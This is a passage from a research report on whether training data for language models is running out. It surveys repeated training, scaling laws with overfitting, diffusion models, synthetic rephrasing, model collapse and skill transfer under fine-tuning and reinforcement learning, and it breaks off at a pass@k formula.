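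The savings also depend on having far more compute than the rule of 20 prescribes for the available text. The 3.75-fold saving required training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for about 16 passes each over 200 million tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, that takes about 10,000 times the compute that the rule of 20 prescribes for that much text. Kim and colleagues say that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. At those rates, a developer whose compute and text are in balance today would need between six and seven years to have that much extra compute. Stronger weight decay is an exception because it requires no extra compute.

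### Laws that include overfitting

In 2026 several groups tried to write overfitting into the scaling law. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

P is a constant estimated from the runs. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large and halves if there is twice as much unique text. In fuller versions of the law, which fit better, the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

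This changes how a developer should use extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting more of it into extra passes over the data than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, a larger model with fewer passes was better. They tested this by training the model that each law favoured on 500 million unique tokens with a fixed compute budget.

| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
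|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (2026) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The largest model performed clearly best here, and Lovelace and colleagues' choice also performed best in their two other tests.

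Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate three causes of a high loss. In the notation used here, they add them up as:

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

The first term is large when the model is too small, the second when training is too short, and the third when the model is too large for the amount of unique text and overfits. As h increases, the loss rises from its minimum towards that of a model that has learned nothing. The law was fitted to low-compute training runs and used to predict the loss of runs with more compute or data. It beat five earlier laws in 16 of 18 tests, including all ten that used published results from language models.

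Bryant and Liu also show how to divide a budget between buying data and training on it. When data is free, their answer matches that of Hoffmann and colleagues. As data becomes more expensive, the best strategy is to buy less of it and train on it for more passes. That could matter for licensed books or expert-written text, which cost far more per token than web pages.

Bryant and Liu's law implies that any fixed collection of text has a best model size, beyond which larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues found no such limit once they tuned weight decay for each size. The two results are compatible, because Bryant and Liu say their constants apply only to one way of training. Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. So the training settings caused a good part of the limit that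 seemed to come from the text in 2023.

### Repeating only the scarce part

Developers rarely repeat their whole data set. More often they repeat scarce text and mix it with plentiful text, as Microsoft did with its mathematics. Sedova and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their main experiments mixed a small amount of German text with as much English as the models could use.

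The models could go through the scarce German text 15 to 20 times before further repetition made them worse at German. The fresh English text apparently kept them from memorising the German. The number of passes is:

r = h × (total training tokens)/(unique German tokens)

Here h is the share of German in the mixture. If German makes up 5% of a 20-billion-token run and the developer has 100 million unique German tokens, the model sees each one 10 times. Sedova and colleagues found that r determined when overfitting began, whatever combination of share and collection size produced it. They got similar results with French, Swahili and mathematics.

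Larger models overfitted after fewer repeats, but they still reached a lower loss on German than smaller ones. The best number of repeats therefore falls as models grow, so the figure of 15 to 20 may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. The mixture law explained 95% of the variation in the German results for a single model size, but only 65% when the researchers used the smaller models to predict the results of their largest.

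Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. They sorted web pages by quality and trained models on mixtures that favoured the top 1%, the top 10% and other selections. After 30 billion tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with a selection several times larger from the rest of the top 10%. A narrower selection had been better early in training, before the model had seen it too often. So the right quality filter depends on the length of the training run, and a developer who keeps scaling up should gradually loosen it.

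### Three kinds of shortage

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, use the value of repeated text to work out which input a training run lacks. For a model of a given size, they distinguish these situations:

- Training is compute-bound if more passes over the same text would still reduce the loss.
- It is data-bound if extra passes no longer help but new text would.
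- It is model-bound if neither would help and only a larger model could do better.

This makes the claim that data is the binding constraint testable, at least for pretraining. A developer who has made only one pass over good text probably isn't limited by data yet. But the range in which extra passes help seems to shrink as models grow. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens, and found that R* fell as models got larger and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rose. Assuming a constant R* made the predictions noticeably worse.

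Extended to larger models, their law implies that the four-pass rule is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, their published constants imply that repeating a text can be worth at most as much as training on about five times as much unique text for a 600-million-parameter model, and only about 1.2 times as much for a trillion-parameter model. If that were true, reuse would do almost nothing for the largest models.

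The trillion-parameter figure is an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold, and the predicted fall may be too steep. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model is well outside the range that Qin and colleagues studied, so it offers a check, though a rough one because the two groups used different text and settings. Qin and colleagues' constants imply that four passes should have raised the model's loss by about 2%, but the measured increase was 0.5%. Qin and colleagues also tested their law by fitting it to models of up to 30 million parameters and predicting the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is good for such a forecast but much larger than the effect of a few extra passes.

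They also tested rephrasing each document as an alternative to repeating it, which the next section covers.

### Diffusion models

Some researchers think masked diffusion models could reuse the same text far more often than ordinary language models. Ordinary models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. When a masked diffusion model is trained, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. On the next pass, the program hides different tokens, so the model has a new problem to solve with the same passage.

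When text is plentiful, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of model with scarce text, training 100 of each on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. The autoregressive models were ahead at first, but with enough compute the diffusion models overtook them. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500. The paper estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 in the 2023 law.

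In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover on a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, for about 150 passes, and it overtook an autoregressive model trained with matching settings. Another of their diffusion models, trained on only a billion unique tokens, scored just over 33% on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions. That is impressive for so little text, but guessing would score 25%.

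The comparisons may have been unfair to autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, and Kim and colleagues had shown that this is far too low for autoregressive models on repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens with stronger weight decay. These are the losses for a model with 257 million parameters.

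| Kind of model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's large lead disappeared. Its reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the small difference in the last column doesn't show that it was worse. Xu and colleagues got similar results at two other sizes and concluded that poor settings for the autoregressive models explained most of the reported gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the diffusion models' advantage mainly to token dropout, which hides tokens at random. With dropout and weight decay, autoregressive models matched or outperformed diffusion models.

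Ni and colleagues disagree, saying that adding noise to an autoregressive model's input or parameters helps but doesn't close the gap. Their test on Python code used 100 times as much unique text as Xu and colleagues' comparison, so the advantage might return at larger scales. At small scales, though, Xu and colleagues have the better evidence, because their comparison removed a known handicap.

Developers can also borrow the useful part without changing the kind of model, as Xu and colleagues did by also training on passages with blanked-out tokens. Added to strong weight decay, this method improved loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and by about 0.03 for their two largest.

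### From small experiments to the largest models

All these experiments were much smaller than commercial training runs. Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens for its 2026 model, about 160 times the largest amount in the table.

| Work | Largest model trained from scratch (parameters) | Most unique text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 100 million |
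| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 6 billion |
| Sedova and colleagues | 805 million | 2.5 billion, in the scarce part |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion |

Kim and colleagues' largest model also differed from the biggest commercial models in having seven parameters for every unique token. Those commercial models usually have far fewer parameters than tokens. Lovelace and colleagues' formula implies that such a model should hardly overfit in the first few repeats, but Qin and colleagues' formula implies that the repeats should help it little. No published experiment at commercial scale shows which effect matters more.

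Microsoft made about two passes over its code and science text, which suggests that moderate reuse still works for large models. But Microsoft also suspects that repetitive sources held back one of its earlier models, which is consistent with Qin and colleagues' warning.

It therefore seems reasonable to expect about four passes over good text, and more over a small, valuable part of a mixture. A twofold saving from better settings also looks plausible, since Kim and colleagues found it at every data set size they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The fivefold saving is much less relevant to developers today, because few have thousands of times more compute than their text requires.

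Even a fivefold saving in text would delay a shortage by less than two years if developers' demand grew 2.4 times a year, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Their forecast already includes part of this benefit, because they multiplied the stock of usable text by two to five to allow for repetition. If demand grows more slowly, as the disclosed training sets suggest, the delay would be longer.

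### What reuse can't supply

These studies mostly measure loss on unseen text of the same kind as the training text. A lower loss shows that a model has learned more of what such text contains, but not that it has learned about subjects the text leaves out. Kim and colleagues could use so much less data in mathematics because their 4 billion tokens were sampled from the same collection as the full 73 billion. No number of passes over that collection would teach a model how a particular company restores its database, or what happened after the text was collected.

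Reuse could still help where a few good records exist. Sedova and colleagues' results suggest mixing a small set of complete trajectories with plenty of other data and repeating the small set many times. But none of these groups tested this on trajectories, and the smallest scarce dataset in the mixture experiments had 10 million tokens. A company with two dozen serious incidents a year would collect only 2.4 million tokens in that time, even if each record ran to 100,000 tokens.

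## Whether models can write useful training text

A developer can have one model write four versions of a page to train another model on, instead of showing it the same page four times. Such synthetic text already makes up a large part of some training sets, such as Trinity Large's. It helps in controlled tests, mostly when developers mix it with human writing and when the model writing it works from a real source. It is much less able to supply knowledge that no person wrote down.

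### How developers make it

Rephrasing starts from an existing page. *Kimi K2* describes a procedure in which a program cuts a long text into pieces of about 256 tokens, a language model rewrites them in order, and the program joins them up again. The model sees the surrounding text as it rewrites each piece, so that the result is coherent. The prompts are varied to produce different styles and points of view. A final check compares the meaning of each new passage with the original, since a rewrite that changes a date would teach the model trained on it something false. Moonshot AI also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated good mathematical texts from other languages into English.

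Textbook-style writing needs much less source material. A program picks a topic, and a model writes a chapter about it from what it learned in training. The public collection Cosmopedia contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, or about 27 billion tokens, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI. This method can cover any subject the writing model knows, but it also passes on that model's gaps and mistakes.

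Developers can also expand a small set of chosen documents into a large one. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a method called SYNTH, which starts from 58,000 Wikipedia articles in several languages. A model writes tasks based on the articles, with reasoning and answers, and looks up relevant passages as it works. The developer can therefore control which facts the trained model memorises. A version of the SYNTH dataset that other researchers tested has 80 billion tokens, more than a million for each article.

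A fourth method, covered further on, keeps the original text and adds the reasoning that its author left out.

### Rephrasing compared with repetition

Moonshot AI compared rephrasing training text with simply repeating it, using an early version of K2. It trained the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions from the SimpleQA test.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
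|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Each fact appeared about ten times in training in every case. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the text once, and using ten different versions instead of one added only 1.5 points. So rephrasing may have helped more by making the text clearer than by varying it. This was only one test of factual recall. Moonshot AI was cautious about extending the method, rephrasing each of its large collections at most twice, and its report lists factual accuracy and invented content among the unsolved problems.

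The Stanford group that had studied training with unlimited compute tested much heavier rephrasing in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They again used 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger model, rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They measured the trained model's loss on ordinary web pages, so getting better at predicting the rewrites did not by itself count as an improvement.

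The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, and the improvement levelled off at about 32 rewritten versions of each document. Ordinary training would need an estimated 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. The 32 versions total about 3.7 billion tokens, but their estimated benefit equals that of about 96 million extra tokens of real text, so it takes nearly 40 synthetic tokens to match one new human-written token.

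Kim and colleagues got more from the same rewrites by joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument" with the original at the end. This increased the saving to 1.64 times. They suspect the original works best last because it is more detailed than the rewrites. Predicting a detailed text from a simplified one is harder than the reverse, and may teach the model more. The arrangement also let them train for longer before the model overfitted.

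Adding explanations inside each document did better still, at 1.80 times. If that saving held for the largest models, it would delay a shortage by about eight months at the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

### How much synthetic text to use

In practice, developers mix synthetic text with far larger amounts of human text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out which mixtures work. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers compared unfiltered web text with three kinds of model-written text: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbooks. They measured each model's loss on a varied collection of human writing.

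Training only on rephrased pages was no better than training on the raw web, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose somewhat in larger ones.

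The fivefold to tenfold saving probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the comparison was with unfiltered web pages. A good filter also removes the advertising and clutter that rephrasing removes. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text was worse for larger models than for smaller ones.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered collection of web text called DCLM. In their main experiments, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half real, and scored them on 12 tests. Of eight rephrasing prompts from earlier work, only one, which asked for varied questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM, and five did worse.

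Four new prompts did better. They were instructions for the model to turn each page into a maths problem, a table, a list of common questions or a tutorial. DCLM scores 13.8 in the table below.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Table | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Common questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Niklaus and colleagues got their best results when 60% to 80% of the training text was synthetic, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Much of the gap may come from how the two groups measured results. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, which favours training on human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which resemble their synthetic formats. Training on their table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points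 but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense. They warn that some of the gain may come from matching the format of the tests.

Both groups found that the writing model doesn't need to be very large. Kang and colleagues got no better results from a 70-billion-parameter model than from one with 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit above one billion for most prompts. Varied output mattered more than closely following instructions. When asked for maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions almost perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same heading. Only about two thirds of a sample of outputs from SmolLM2, a small open model, included a complete solution, yet models trained on its text performed better. Rephrasing with small models takes fairly little computing. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700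 hours of computing on H100 chips.

### Getting past the "data wall"

DatologyAI claims that good synthetic text can improve models beyond the limit that scarce human text would impose. *BeyondWeb* tested this by training one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaging their scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5% |
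| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, plus a rephrased version of it | 49.2% |
| Half good web text, half BeyondWeb synthetic text | 50.4% |

The last two results are impressive, but the test hardly involved a shortage of web text. Doubling the amount of different web text improved the score by only 0.7 points, which fits the earlier finding that a second pass over the same text is nearly as good as new text. The models had little to gain from more web pages, so the synthetic text must have helped in some other way.

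Synthetic text may help because it packs more information into each token. DatologyAI found that plain summaries of web pages did almost as well as Cosmopedia's textbooks, with both scoring about 47%. Synthetic text may also resemble the tests more closely than ordinary web text does. Less than 2.7% of the web text DatologyAI sampled was conversational, while people mostly use language models through conversation. The model that wrote the text may also have added knowledge from its own training, which DatologyAI acknowledges for the continuations. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, but synthetic text also did better in its larger experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with 40% BeyondWeb text scored 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for one trained only on lightly filtered web pages.

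Developers can relieve a shortage more directly by rewriting text they would otherwise throw away. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a good web collection with rephrased versions of poor pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. The poor pages scored only 8.8 in their original form. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where good text is scarcer. A model rewrote 84 billion tokens of weak German text as textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with.

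These results suggest that more of the web is usable than the 10% to 40% used in the Epoch AI estimate. How much more is unclear, because much of the rejected text is copies and template pages, which contain little to rewrite.

### Reconstructing the reasoning behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore the thinking that a finished text leaves out. They call the missing background and reasoning the latent thoughts of a text, and their method works as follows:

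1. A program splits a document into short chunks.
2. For each chunk, a language model reads what comes before it and the chunk itself, then writes the knowledge and reasoning that would lead from one to the other.
3. The program places this passage before the chunk in about half the cases and after it in the rest.
4. A new model trains on the result by predicting the next token, as in ordinary pretraining.

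The model learns to reason its way to what the author wrote when the thought comes before the text. If the thought comes after, the model learns to work out the reasoning behind a text it has just read, so it can later write such reasoning itself.

One of their examples is a web tutorial on principal component analysis, a way of finding the main directions in which data varies. The tutorial's first step is to shift the data so that its average is zero. The added passage explains that without this step, the calculation would partly reflect where the data lies instead of only how it spreads.

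Ruan and colleagues further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a limited amount of mathematical web text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 5.7% after training on the raw text, 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases, and 25.4% after training with latent thoughts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was much better at mathematics than the small model, so its explanations probably passed on some of that ability.

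A second experiment deals with part of that objection. After a little initial help, the small model wrote the latent thoughts itself. It produced several candidates for each chunk, and the procedure favoured those that best accounted for the real text. The researchers trained a new model on the result and repeated the process, and performance improved over at least three rounds. *Quiet-STaR*, a 2024 method, had already used a similar idea. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote short rationales as it read web pages, and training rewarded the ones that helped it predict what came next. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, without any training on such problems.

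Both methods use a person's actual words as the check, so they don't need a separate verifier to distinguish useful reasoning from useless reasoning. But the reconstruction is only a plausible route to the text. Given the shop's published paragraph about its checkout outage, a model could write a sensible investigation that goes straight to the database. Nothing would lead it to include the engineer's wrong guess about the software update.

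### How models collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse by training each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the models gradually lost information about the real data.

When models train on text written by other models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 100 unusual facts, each in a single document. A model learns exactly how common every fact is and writes a million new documents. Each unusual fact should appear once on average, but by chance some will appear twice and others not at all. The chance that a given fact is missing is about 37% (0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times). The next model trains only on the new documents, so it can't know a fact that they leave out. The table shows how many of the 100 facts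 survive on average, and how many would survive if each had started in ten documents.

| Generation | Facts that began in 1 document | Facts that began in 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 2 | 47 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 96 |
| 10 | 16 | 82 |
| 20 | 9 | 60 |

Common facts remain, so the text still looks normal while its variety shrinks. Numerical data also loses variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that if each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model's curve, the curve eventually narrows to a single point.

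The example assumes a learner whose only errors come from chance. Real models also make systematic errors, such as preferring common phrases, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that such biases speed up collapse.

### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing real text

Developers have little reason to throw away their human text, so the experiment used an unusual way to train. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each new model's output to it, and collapse no longer occurred.

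A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every model has to estimate one number, such as the average length of a sentence, and a batch of real text gives an expected squared error of 1. If each model trains only on a batch written by the last one, it inherits the old error and adds a new one of the same size, so the error after k generations is k. If the model trains on all the batches so far, the newest batch is only 1/k of its data. Its random error then counts for 1/k as much, or 1/k² when squared. The total is:

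1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares both cases with one in which a developer adds a new batch of real text each time.

| Generation | Replace the old text | Add synthetic text | Add real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.64 | 0 |

The error in the middle column stays bounded but never falls below 1, the error from the first batch of real text alone. Adding unselected model output to real text therefore keeps the error from growing indefinitely but doesn't improve on the real text.

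This helps make sense of later studies, which seem to contradict one another. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reviews some that find errors level off when data accumulates, and others that find collapse persists in mixtures or that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a result that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone, as in the table. Part of the disagreement is about words, because researchers use "model collapse" in several senses, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as a complete loss of information about the original data, while others use "model collapse" for any result worse than training on real data.

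Researchers agree more about how to prevent the worst outcomes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. Adding new real data in each round of training also helps.

Some kinds of synthetic text do less harm than theory predicted, though. Earlier work found that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rephrased web pages, and mixtures containing them worked better than web text alone. Mixtures containing synthetic textbooks did show some of the predicted harm. Those textbooks were generated from keywords, so their content depended on what the model had retained from training, whereas the rephrased pages kept content written by people.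 But Kang and colleagues studied only one generation of synthetic text, so they could have missed damage that builds up over several generations.

### What a model can learn from its own output

There is a general argument that synthetic text can't help at all. Let W be the facts about the world, T the text a model trains on, and S the text it then writes. If the model learned about the world only through T, a theorem called the data processing inequality says:

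I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model's writing can't reveal more about the world than the text it was trained on, so in principle a second model would do at least as well training on that original text.

The theorem is correct, but many of the experiments above don't meet its condition. The writing model had usually been trained on far more text than the model that learned from it, so its output could contain outside knowledge. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to write its training text, and needs to know how much of the benefit would remain without one.

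Kim and colleagues tested for this borrowing by making the learning model five times larger while keeping the same writing model. If rephrasing mainly transferred knowledge from a stronger model, the larger learning model should have benefited less, but it benefited more. This isn't conclusive, because the larger learning model was still much weaker than the writing model. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

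The theorem also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. Euclid's axioms determine every theorem of his geometry, so by this measure a book of proofs adds no information to them, but a student who has read only the axioms still learns a great deal from the book. In the same way, a model can use computation to work out what several documents jointly imply and write it down, so that the next model doesn't have to repeat the work. The latent thoughts that the small model wrote for itself are probably an example.

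The Stanford group's earlier work on distillation showed that even plain copying can help a little. In the 2026 paper, the benefit disappeared when the group averaged the predictions of many models trained this way. Their estimated limit was 3.32, compared with 3.31 for models trained only on real text. That fits a theory that the copy combines the different things two models learned from the same text. Rephrasing still helped after this kind of averaging.

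Checking a model's answers can add information from outside the training text. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time. If the next model trains on all its answers, 80% of the examples are wrong. A perfect verifier would remove all the wrong ones. If a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 17% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, about 83% of the answers accepted by the same verifier are wrong. Checking therefore needs to be most accurate on the hardest problems, which helps explain why synthetic text has worked so well in mathematics and programming, where many answers can be checked reliably.

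Depue's point about unrecorded facts still holds, because neither computation nor checking against existing text can supply them. They have to come from an outside source, such as a person or a program that reads a company's logs. Without such a source, the model can only guess, and 32 rephrasings of a wrong guess would make it appear well supported in the next model's training data.

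## Whether skills spread to tasks that lack data

A model trained on no records of a job might still do it well by using skills learned elsewhere. Debugging software, for example, could teach a model to test a guess and drop it when the evidence contradicts it, as the engineer did during the checkout outage. Such transfer can't supply unrecorded facts, but it could greatly reduce the number of jobs that need their own data. In Farboodi and colleagues' economic model, automation can't stall if there is enough transfer.

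### What each side predicts

People who want to collect data for every job expect a field with little data to stay hard for models until someone collects more. They think better coding would barely help a model with accounting, and that its accounting would improve roughly as fast as accounting records came in. People who think general skill is enough expect accounting to improve along with coding, perhaps after a delay, with a few examples covering what is specific to the job.

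Forethought's view of today's models is closer to the first group's, although it expects better learning methods later. It says that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. If that continues, automating AI research might require data or RL environments for most parts of the work. Forethought also treats poor generalisation and poor sample efficiency as aspects of one weakness, since both make a model bad at anything it has seen little of.

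### Imitation and RL when the rules change

The obvious use for recordings of people at work is to train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on a task and then changed the rules.

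One task was a card game in which the model combined four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was navigating city streets. The model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

| Test under the new rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
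|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, in images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. After SFT, the model got almost every step wrong, presumably because it kept using the compass directions it had copied. RL helped in all four tests, but only by about three points in the card game.

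Recordings are still useful despite this problem. Without some SFT beforehand, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. RL also couldn't repair a model that had copied one rule for too long during SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 follow-up, suggests that choosing examples carefully could narrow the gap between SFT and RL. It also cites a case in which fairly small models learned to reason better by copying a stronger model than through RL.

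Both tests changed one rule within a familiar task. That is about as big a change as a bookkeeper faces in a new tax year, and much smaller than the change a programmer faces when taking up bookkeeping.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether skills transfer between subjects. Using only mathematics, they trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer.

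| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points but the medical score by less than three, which is roughly what we would expect if reasoning transfers and knowledge doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at programming, medicine and ordinary conversation.

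The planning result looks spectacular, but both methods raised the score by more than 50 points, so the original model may simply have failed to answer in the expected form. This matters because Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

T = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere)/(average relative gain in mathematics)

RL has a T of 79.6 on the four other reasoning tests, but nearly nine tenths of the gain in the numerator comes from the planning test. T is based on relative gains, which are huge when the starting score is tiny, so 79.6 doesn't necessarily mean that four fifths of the improvement carried over.

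Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 reasoning models that other groups had released. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved at other things, and skills transferred more in the models trained with RL than in those trained with SFT. These models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

However, none of the subjects in the table is short of text. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, finds strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, and attributes it to the large amount of pretraining text on all three. It finds little transfer to subjects with less text, such as abstract logic. The survey also reports that training only on very hard competition mathematics can make a model worse at simple programming.

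### From one environment to another

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides a closer test for jobs with many steps. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated text worlds at a time and tested it in the other three. The worlds were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

In early experiments, the model got worse in the other worlds as it got better in the one it practised in. The size of the decline varied, and similarity between worlds predicted it poorly. Practising Sokoban left the model better at laboratory work than practising in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. Liu and colleagues think the most helpful worlds give the model a lot of information to sort through and require long plans. Four worlds are too few to establish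 this. But the model held up better in the other worlds when the researchers added irrelevant details to the descriptions without changing the tasks, which supports part of the explanation.

If this is right, developers could build a smaller number of demanding simulations and hope the skill spreads to other jobs, instead of building a realistic simulation of every job.

The laboratory results fit poorly with that hope. The model's success rate in the laboratory was close to zero, and extensive RL there didn't change that. It began to succeed only after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations. With further fine-tuning, the model kept its skill in the worlds that the demonstrations covered but lost more of it in the others.

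### Whether RL adds abilities

RL can help with thinly covered jobs only if it can teach a model something that pretraining didn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that at present it mostly can't. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

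pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

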